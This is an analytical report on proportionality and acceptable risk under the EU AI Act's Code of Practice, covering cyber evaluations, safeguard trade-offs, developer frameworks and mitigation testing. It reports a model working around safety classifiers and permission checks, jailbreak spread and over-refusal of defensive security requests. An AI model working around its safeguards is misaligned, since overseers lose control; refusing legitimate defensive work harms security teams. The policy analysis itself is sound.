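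In the proposed balancing step, the assessor considers the model's risk profile, including their confidence in the current estimate, and the burden relative to the provider's size and capacity. If there is no estimate yet, the assessor can use early signs such as the amount of training data or the expected number of users. The preferred approach is to start with cheap tests, stop if the model clearly fails them, and move to harder ones if it does not.

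### The cyber case

The paper's worked example is a malicious person who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The paper compares three existing methods. In all three, the model gets repeated attempts at tasks in a controlled environment.

HonestCyberEval is the simplest and cheapest of these tests. It shows the model the specific pieces of code where the test's designers planted a flaw. Real attackers don't get this help, so a model's success is only weak evidence of danger. Failure is more informative, because a model that can't exploit a flaw it has been shown is unlikely to succeed without that help.

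BountyBench is closer to how security experts work. It covers more stages of an attack, so it is better at telling models apart and showing where they fail. However, the tester has to set up and coordinate several systems and pay for more computing.

CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws of the three, and the model must both find a flaw and develop a working exploit for it. The large number of tasks makes the results more statistically reliable. It appears to be the most expensive.

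The paper considers all three methods suitable for this scenario, although none covers other kinds of attack, such as breaking encryption. Each method also passes the necessity step, because neither of the others can match its effectiveness at a lower burden. In the remaining balancing step, a regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require BountyBench or CyberGym only if there were signs of higher risk.

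The comparison is qualitative, with no measured costs or scores for informational value, and Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote it, also helped create HonestCyberEval. The cheap first step is probably much less useful now for the leading models. OpenAI has said that Astra, without safeguards, can use previously unknown flaws to run code in browsers hardened against attack. A model like that would almost certainly pass HonestCyberEval, so the regulator would still have to run the more expensive tests.

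Even with better data, the final choice would still require what Mougan and colleagues call "a scientifically grounded normative judgment". Measurements can show how much more a regulator would learn from CyberGym than from BountyBench, but whether that extra knowledge is worth what it takes to obtain is partly a question of values.

### Extending the test to mitigations

Mougan and colleagues do not apply their method to mitigations, so what follows extends it. The benefit of a safeguard is the risk it removes. Its burden includes the cost to the developer and the legitimate use it blocks.

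Although a regulator can settle for a less informative test if a better one is too expensive, a signatory to the Code cannot use a weaker safeguard if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Measure 4.2 allows it to proceed only if the risks are acceptable.

A developer might host, on its own servers, a model that can write working exploits. Criminals want this capability, but so do security teams, who use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real and that a fix works. The developer has three main ways to prevent misuse.

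*Refusal training* often blocks harmless requests along with dangerous ones, because attackers and defenders use the same words. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. The three models tested refused 12.2% of all the requests, 34.3% of those for analysing malicious software, and 43.8% of those for system hardening (making a system more difficult to attack). These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2024.

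Saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders) did not help the students. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such statements as tricks, which is understandable because attackers can make the same claim.

*Account vetting* avoids this problem by checking who the user is before the conversation starts. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced two levels of vetted access, as Poireault (2026) reported in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen cybersecurity requests, which OpenAI acknowledged "can also block legitimate defensive work". Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber and, since November, GPT-6 Cyber.

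Vetting also blocks people, but different ones. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting favours companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts over the independent programmers who maintain open-source software. Since September, OpenAI has had a billion-dollar programme of subsidised access and training that lists open-source maintainers among its beneficiaries. The programme would reduce the burden on maintainers if enough of the help reaches them.

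*Withholding a capability* means not offering it, at least for a time. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first. The public version reviews and repairs code but refuses to write exploits.

The figures in the table below are invented to show how the comparison works. Refusal training appears twice, in an older version that refuses almost anything that sounds like hacking and a newer, more selective one. "Cost" is the yearly cost to the developer, including lost sales, and the last column shows the share of legitimate requests for exploits that go unanswered.

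| Safeguard | Risk removed | Cost | Legitimate use blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, older version | 40% | €2 million | 60% |
| Refusal training, newer version | 55% | €2 million | 30% |
| Account vetting | 75% | €10 million | 35% |
| Withholding the capability | 95% | €30 million | 100% |

The newer refusal training dominates the older version because it removes more risk and blocks less legitimate work at the same cost. The older version therefore fails the necessity step, and a developer that has both has no good reason to use it. Account vetting also removes more risk and blocks less legitimate work than the older version, but it costs more, so it does not dominate.

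The other three options are all on the frontier, so choosing between them means giving something up. Moving from the newer refusal training to vetting removes another 20 percentage points of risk but adds €8 million in costs and 5 points of blocked work. Moving from vetting to withholding also removes another 20 points of risk but adds €20 million in costs and 65 points of blocked work. Most people would find the first step easier to justify than the second.

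The acceptable level of risk can override that preference. If the developer has to remove at least 70% of the risk, refusal training alone is not enough. If it has to remove 90%, only withholding qualifies, so there is no trade-off to weigh. A developer could also combine safeguards, so a full comparison would include a row for each realistic combination.

Improvements like those in the first two rows do happen. OpenAI reported a "Pareto improvement" from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, which handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. That result covers requests in general, so it does not show the same improvement for cybersecurity requests.

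Researchers disagree about how to make refusals more precise. Campbell and colleagues want models to work out what the user intends. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging a request by its technical content rather than the user's stated intent. They weigh the answer's contribution to an attack, the danger of that attack and the request's technical complexity against the answer's value to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. This applies the balancing step to a single request. Their approach seems safer for high-stakes requests because stated intentions are easy to fake.

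### Beneficial uses

Recital (f) of the Code treats the loss of useful capabilities as something to avoid, and gives the example of reducing biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". It also states that precise safeguards take more technical effort than blunt ones, so a developer that has not yet built the newer refusal training in the table would face a trade-off between the cost of developing it and the useful work blocked without it.

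In cybersecurity, blocking legitimate work can also increase the risk a safeguard is meant to reduce. If a hospital's security team cannot test a repair, the hospital may stay open to attack, while criminals switch to models without safeguards. An assessor should subtract this added risk from the risk the safeguard removes, and count only the other losses, such as wasted time, as a burden. Counting the unrepaired flaw as both added risk and a burden would make the safeguard look worse than it is.

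### Small companies

Under recital (h), small and medium-sized enterprises and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps" should have simpler ways to comply where this is proportionate. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act added definitions of both groups that follow existing Commission recommendations (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Broadly, small and medium-sized enterprises have fewer than 250 employees and small mid-caps have fewer than 750, and both must also stay under certain financial limits.

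The relief for small signatories is mostly administrative. They may provide less detail in their Model Reports, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. They can put one board member in charge of overseeing risk instead of a committee, and can ask the AI Office for help with monitoring their models after release and arranging outside evaluations.

The commitments on safety and security mitigations contain no such relief. This makes sense because a model that can attack a power grid is just as dangerous when a company of 50 people made it. A small company that cannot afford to vet its users could still withhold the dangerous capability or delay the release.

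### Self-inflicted burdens

Mougan and colleagues would also consider how far a provider's constraints are "self-inflicted", but they give no examples. A tight launch date would be one. According to the Code, evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and methods. A company that announces a launch for next week cannot fairly object that 20 days of testing would disrupt its plans. If assessors accepted that objection, companies could reduce their duties by planning badly.

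But some self-imposed constraints benefit other people. A developer might protect users' privacy by not storing their conversations, and then find it hard to monitor for misuse. The inconvenience to the developer should carry little weight, since it chose the design, but the loss of privacy should carry more because it would fall on users.

### The precautionary principle

All these comparisons require an estimate of the risk. When there is little evidence, the precautionary principle applies. In the strong version that Teichmann describes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, an action should be avoided if it may cause severe public harm and the science is uncertain.

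The Code's version of the precautionary principle is milder. Recital (g) gives the principle an "important role", particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. The only consequence it states is that signatories should take current trends in adoption and research into account when they identify risks. It does not require them to choose the strongest safeguard whenever they are unsure.

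Mougan and colleagues argue, on precautionary grounds, that the need to keep testing until evaluators are reasonably confident in the risk estimate should weigh heavily in judging proportionality. Applied to mitigations, this suggests relying on cautious figures until better ones are available. Suppose the newer refusal training in the table removes somewhere between 25% and 55% of the risk, but nobody knows the exact figure. A cautious assessor would plan on 25% and might also ask for vetting. If later tests supported the higher figure, the developer could ask to relax the vetting.

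Precaution can weaken the balancing step of a proportionality test, but the necessity step still applies. When the possible harm is a catastrophe and limited evidence makes it hard to rule out, almost any burden looks small by comparison, so a regulator who fears the worst could justify nearly anything in the balancing step. Under the necessity step, however large the possible harm, a developer need not use the more burdensome of two equally effective safeguards.

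Teichmann sees the two principles working together in the AI Act. The Act bans a few uses of AI outright as a precaution and otherwise scales duties to the risk. That division is less helpful for general-purpose models because the Act does not ban any of them as such, so a provider and the AI Office have to apply both principles to the same decision.

### Proportionality as an excuse

The opposite danger is that developers use proportionality to justify weak safeguards. A company that does not want to vet its customers can choose a high estimate of the cost and a low estimate of the risk, then declare vetting disproportionate. The company also holds most of the data needed for both estimates.

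Article 56(2)(d) of the AI Act does not mention the provider's finances, and Measure 4.2 of the Code applies however expensive the better safeguards are, so a provider has limited room to argue that a safeguard is disproportionate because it costs too much. A provider that has not signed the Code has more room to argue this, because Measure 4.2 does not bind it.

The AI Office can also check a company's figures against those of its competitors. If two rivals vet their users at a modest cost, a third will struggle to argue that vetting is unaffordable. Checking the estimate of risk is harder, particularly for harms that have never happened.

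Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a signatory can avoid expensive safeguards more easily by setting lenient criteria than by exaggerating the safeguards' cost. If the criteria are lenient enough, refusal training alone will meet them.

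## Setting the level of risk that counts as acceptable

Each signatory to the Code writes its own acceptance criteria, the tests it will use to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and puts them in its Safety and Security Framework. The Code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe and no maximum number of deaths. Under the Code's rules, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, a signatory must finalise its Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days after that finalisation. It may change the criteria later, but each new version needs a changelog that says what changed and why. A signatory can therefore choose lenient criteria, but it cannot hide them from the AI Office or change them without explanation after a disappointing test.

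### What Measure 4.1 requires

Most of the criteria are systemic risk tiers. A tier is a level of danger, defined mainly by what a model can do. A signatory may also consider the model's tendencies, such as deceiving people, or estimates of the risk. Signatories must use tiers for the Code's four named risks, but may use a different kind of criterion for any other systemic risk that tiers don't suit.

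Each tier must be measurable. A tier defined as "enables most people without laboratory training to complete a specified procedure" might qualify, since a tester could recruit such people and count how many succeed. "Dangerously good at biology" would not, because two testers could disagree about whether a model had reached it.

At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Otherwise a signatory whose model was already in the top tier could keep releasing more capable models without triggering a new safeguard. The signatory must also outline the mitigations each tier requires and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

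The signatory must also describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, and justify why deciding this way keeps each risk acceptable. For example, if a company's rule is that any model in its second biology tier gets a classifier, the company has to explain why the risk that remains with the classifier in place is low enough. The explanation has to cover how many people would try to misuse the model, how many would get past the classifier, and how much harm they could do.

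The signatory must also justify the *overall* systemic risk, because small risks add up. If a signatory accepted a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from each of the four named risks, and the four were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, which someone who would tolerate 1% might well reject. The Code does not explain how to combine the risks, and a signatory may have no numbers to combine, because Measure 3.4 accepts a label such as "moderate" as an estimate.

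A company can save drafting time by starting from a template released by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The template draws mainly on the Code and has a section on accepting risk. It leaves placeholders, so the company still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The safety margin

Signatories must apply their criteria with a safety margin, which allows for the possibility that their judgement is too optimistic. Measure 4.1 lists three kinds of uncertainty the margin must cover. The danger can grow after the assessment, for instance because the model becomes more capable. The assessment can be wrong, as similar ones have been in the past, for instance because testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. The safeguards can fail if people find a way around them or the model itself subverts them.

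The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code doesn't give a size. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it can matter. Suppose a company is willing to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model enables a mass-casualty attack, and its best estimate is that the chance without safeguards would be 1 in 100. The share of the risk that its safeguards must remove is:

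1 − (accepted risk ÷ risk without safeguards) = 1 − (0.0001 ÷ 0.01) = 99%

Suppose the testers may have missed some of the model's abilities, so that the chance without safeguards could be as high as 1 in 20. The safeguards must then stop 99.8% of attacks, letting through at most one in 500 instead of one in 100, even though the company's best estimate of the danger has not changed. Doubts about how well the safeguards work would call for a further allowance.

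With capability tiers, the margin usually means acting early. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Framework under the Code, that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and prompting may reveal more.

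Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous level of capability. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support confident predictions about the right size. That is a fair reason to distrust the specific figure, but it is also a reason to want a large margin. Outsiders can't check a general promise to be careful.

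### Models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one

Developers often release small updates and cheaper versions of existing models, and repeating the whole assessment each time would waste effort. Appendix 2 of the Code therefore reduces the requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The developer can skip the outside evaluation before release and does not have to give independent evaluators free access to the model afterwards.

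The reference model must be one the developer knows thoroughly, usually its own, and there must be no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also have put the model through the full assessment, found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report, unless the model was on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published in July 2025.

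To count as similarly safe or safer, the new model must not create any materially different way for the harm to occur. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which are tests that are quick and inexpensive to run. The developer must also be unaware of any difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

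Risk could still rise gradually, because the developer may disregard a minor increase in capability if it causes no material increase in risk. Suppose each new model is 3% riskier than the one before, and the developer reasonably regards 3% as immaterial. If each model serves as the reference for its successor, the twentieth successor is about 81% riskier than the original (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81).

The Code does not clearly allow or forbid such a chain. A strict reader could object that a model without the outside evaluation has not had the full assessment, and so cannot serve as a reference. A developer could reply that it did everything the Code required for that model. Comparing each new model with the original reference, instead of the latest one, would avoid the problem with little added burden.

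The comparison is also weak on benchmarks where a model already has a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra has one on ExploitBench, so a much more dangerous successor could not score higher and would pass. The AI Office could object that such a benchmark is no longer state of the art.

The exception for older models is harder to defend, because a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody has judged it against Measure 4.1. If the older model later loses that status, for example because evidence of serious misuse emerges, the developer has six months to find another reference or carry out the steps it skipped for the newer model.

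The tiers limit the creep because a model that reaches a new tier needs the mitigations for that tier, however small the last step was. How much protection this gives depends on how far apart the developer has placed its tiers.

### Three ways to define the level

Developers mostly define risk levels through capability thresholds, where a company adds certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. A company can test for a capability before release without guessing how many people will misuse the model. But a capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place.

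A limit based on probability and severity fills that gap. For example, a company could commit to keeping the yearly chance of an incident that kills more than 50 people below 1 in 10,000. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but it does not set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident.

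*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues for an explicit risk limit for two reasons. Without one, a company still decides how much risk to accept through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily see that decision. A limit also makes it obvious when a company later weakens its standard. The paper proposes pairing each danger threshold with a minimum level of safeguard performance, and using risk modelling to show that this level keeps the remaining risk within the limit.

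The drawback of a numerical threshold is that nobody has good data on the probability of an AI-enabled catastrophe. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a precise-looking figure can make a guess seem like a measurement. Even so, a company that gives a rough number has to state assumptions that others can dispute, while a company that only calls the risk "acceptable" does not.

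Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, such as the models and information already available. The result depends heavily on the baseline, especially on whether it changes over time. Some baselines are fixed. OpenAI's second biology tier covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is set against a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. The baseline for OpenAI's lowest cyber tier moves, because that tier includes help equivalent to "publicly available resources", which improve whenever someone releases a better model for download.

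### What developers have written

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets legal duties in California and the EU. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also relies on capability thresholds, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels.

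The table shows some of the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI use, with OpenAI's entries taken from its governance framework.

| Developer and risk | Threshold | Planned safeguards | Target | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Classifiers, access controls, bug bounties, security controls | A "strong argument" that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
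| Anthropic: automated AI research | Models can replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress | Logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, ambitious security research, external review | A "strong argument" that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves | The same |
| OpenAI: chemical and biological weapons | Tier 2: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | "Appropriate" mitigations, fitted to the model and its deployment | Remaining risk within "acceptable levels" | Company leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
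| OpenAI: cyber offence | Tier 2: the model removes bottlenecks for small groups, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The same | The same | The same |
| OpenAI: harmful manipulation | No tiers in the public document | Mainly monitoring after release | The same | The same |

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe dangerous capabilities in much more detail than the level of risk they would accept. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless further mitigations "sufficiently minimize" it, but defines neither phrase numerically. Anthropic asks for a strong argument, and admits that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

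OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1. The Code requires risk tiers for each of its four named risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring catches influence campaigns better than testing a model before release. It may be right, since a persuasive paragraph looks much the same whether a charity or a foreign intelligence service requested it. But OpenAI would comply with the Code only if the unredacted Framework it sends to the AI Office contains tiers that the public summary leaves out.

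OpenAI will also have to define a fourth cyber tier if one of its models reaches Tier 3, the highest. That tier covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. Astra's reported ability to break into hardened browsers suggests that OpenAI's models are at least approaching that level.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber offence or manipulation. This does not show that Anthropic is breaching the Code, because the company says it handles legal requirements beyond the policy's scope in separate documents. An assessor would need those documents to judge its compliance.

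OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin enforcing the duties. It presents the company's work on safety, security, transparency and provenance (showing where content came from) as in line with the EU's rules. The governance framework is more useful for judging acceptable risk because it contains the tiers.

### How the frameworks score

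Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI rated the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, the passages that support it, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. It was 54%, three times the median.

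| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is useful because it compares AI companies with each other rather than with nuclear engineers. If one AI company has already made a commitment, its competitors cannot easily call that commitment impractical. A practice that only one company follows shows what is feasible, though it is not yet best practice under the Code.

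Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. The frameworks tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Risk tolerance is part of risk analysis and evaluation, the area with the lowest peer ceiling, so a company could not find a good example to copy among its competitors. Mitigations for loss of control were also weak, and companies mostly described research directions rather than mitigations.

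Many companies also left themselves discretion over major decisions, writing that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development and not making clear who had the final say. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Cohere, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company that has not signed the Code, each got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail.

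These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may act more or less carefully than it has written. The study also checks whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and scoring involves judgement. Its criteria follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, so the scores partly measure agreement with SaferAI's view of good practice. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which considerably changed the highest-rated framework.

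None of this undermines the finding on risk tolerance, which anyone can check by searching the documents for a number or a measurable condition. A signatory that described acceptable risk as vaguely as these frameworks did would have trouble meeting Measure 4.1, which requires it to justify why its criteria keep the risk acceptable.

### Anthropic's retreat from a unilateral pause

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and a list of measures that it thinks the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic no longer commits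 to taking the industry-wide measures on its own.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what all developers do, so it could rise if one careful company paused while less careful ones continued. The less careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

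The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry and what it plans to do itself is widest for the most dangerous capabilities. If a model could replace the few experts able to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends industry-wide protections that even well-funded groups could not reliably defeat. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on early detection. It expects to meet its industry-wide recommendation for known weapons continuously, but it does not state that expectation for new ones.

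Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Anthropic will then wait until its own measures match theirs.

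Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Commercial pressure would be strongest then, which is arguably when a binding promise would matter most. By Stelling and colleagues' standard, that a company should commit to pausing whenever it cannot achieve the safeguards it has called for, the rewrite is a step backwards. Anthropic's defenders could answer that a company under such pressure would probably abandon an unconditional promise anyway, and that admitting this in advance is more honest. Anthropic also says in the policy that it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" it.

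Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in AI capabilities within one year. In July 2026, it clarified that a steady or slowing pace does not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors the next day that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

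METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive access to private data, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold by mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Well-informed people could therefore agree about the danger and still be unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A risk tier defined by such a threshold would be hard to call measurable under the Code.

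*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause does not cover development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies should slow down and that the law should impose speed limits. Anthropic was therefore willing to hold models back without having promised to. But outsiders had no written rule from which they could have predicted the pause, and they have none for judging when it should end.

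Anthropic has less freedom in the EU than its policy suggests. Because it signed the Code, it must find a model's risks acceptable before proceeding, whatever its competitors do.

### Marginal risk and competitor clauses

OpenAI made a related change in April 2025. Its updated *Preparedness Framework* allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

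OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the same update as strengthening what it means to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. However, the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". If the starting level is unclear, it is hard to tell how far an adjustment has lowered it.

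There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If anyone can download a model that explains how to exploit a certain flaw, a second company that blocks the same explanation inconveniences its legitimate users and barely slows attackers. A fixed standard can also cause a careful company to lose its customers to a less scrupulous competitor, which protects nobody and leaves the careful company with less money for research and less influence over the industry's practices.

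If every company counts only the marginal risk of its own model, they can all overlook the risk their models create together. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with the help of either of two equally capable models. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because the attacker would use the other one. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, yet the two models together have raised the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 5%.

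The baseline can also rise over time without any company breaking its own rules. If one company releases a slightly more dangerous model than its rivals, the rivals may treat that level of risk as the new normal, and each may then go slightly beyond it. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could collectively weaken standards.

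Competition can also raise standards, and Amodei considers this effect underrated. He says he has advised new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies usually then became more interested in those practices. Under Anthropic's policy, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a release. This commitment applies only if matching the safeguard would cost Anthropic about as much as it cost the competitor, or less.

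Whether standards rise or fall also depends on what companies know about each other. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies. A company in that position has to guess how careful its rivals are, and it isn't neutral because it profits from guessing low.

At Anthropic, a decision to go ahead that relies heavily on marginal risk needs approval from the chief executive, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If Anthropic judges the risk across the industry to be high and relies partly on marginal risk, it must also publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. These procedural rules make drift easier to notice but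 do not stop it. A baseline fixed to a particular year, like those in both companies' weapons thresholds, is a stronger safeguard because it stays the same when a rival releases a new model.

The Code does not settle whether a signatory may use marginal risk in its acceptance criteria. Measure 4.1 concerns the risks "stemming from the model", and a developer could argue that an attack does not stem from its model if the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's. The Code also applies marginal reasoning in one place, where it exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

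That exemption supports the opposite reading at least as well. The drafters wrote a marginal-risk rule there, but not for safety mitigations or for accepting risk. They also required tiers to be based on a model's capabilities, which stay the same when a competitor lowers its standards. A signatory can probably use information about other models to estimate how much harm its own would add. It would find it much harder to justify a criterion that loosens whenever a competitor behaves badly, because it has to show that the risk is acceptable, not just that it is common.

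## Measuring how much risk a mitigation removes

Once a developer has set an acceptable level of risk, it has to show that its mitigations bring the model within that level. Signatories to the Code do this in the Model Report they send to the AI Office. They measure how much risk the mitigations remove by comparing the risk from the model with mitigations in place to the risk from the "fully elicited" model, from which testers have drawn out everything it can do.

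There is no agreed way to measure that difference. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and found "a notable lack of stable scientific consensus". Marta Ziosi, the lead author, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code.

### What developers have to test

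Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the developer releases the model. The Code's examples are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further to undo its safety training.

Appendix 3.3 lists three things to consider when testing a mitigation. One is how far it works as planned. Testers can measure this by sending the model ordinary harmful and harmless requests and counting how many of each it blocks.

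Another measure is how far anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted the mitigation. This covers real failures as well as those in tests, so misuse reports and bug bounties (rewards for people who report weaknesses) count as evidence. The model itself can also circumvent a mitigation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, which could still mean hundreds of cases across ten million outputs.

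The last is the probability that the mitigation's effectiveness will change, because attackers learn from one another and developers adjust their safeguards after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update to Claude Fable 5, which hands some biology questions to a less capable model. The update cut these handovers by about 85%, so users got better answers to everyday questions about health and biology. But tests of the original safeguard were no longer good evidence about the one in use, so an assessor would want new tests.

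### From a test score to a probability of harm

Most safeguard tests produce a figure such as the share of harmful requests blocked. The acceptance criteria concern harm, so the developer has to get from one to the other. In simplified form, the calculation is:

expected attacks per year = attempts × share that pass the safeguards × chance that a successful attempt leads to an attack

A safeguard test measures only the middle term, and only if the testers behave like real attackers. Testers may have less time or skill than the people they imitate. They also tend to count each attempt separately, although attackers share what they learn. If one expert publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of novices can copy it, and a near-zero failure rate can rise sharply within a day.

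Repeated attempts also increase the risk. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 200 chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Banning suspicious accounts reduces this risk considerably, but a test that sends requests one at a time would not measure the benefit. Anthropic's May 2025 account of its safeguards lists several measures of this kind, including paying outside firms to monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials, and preparing rapid responses to any that turn up.

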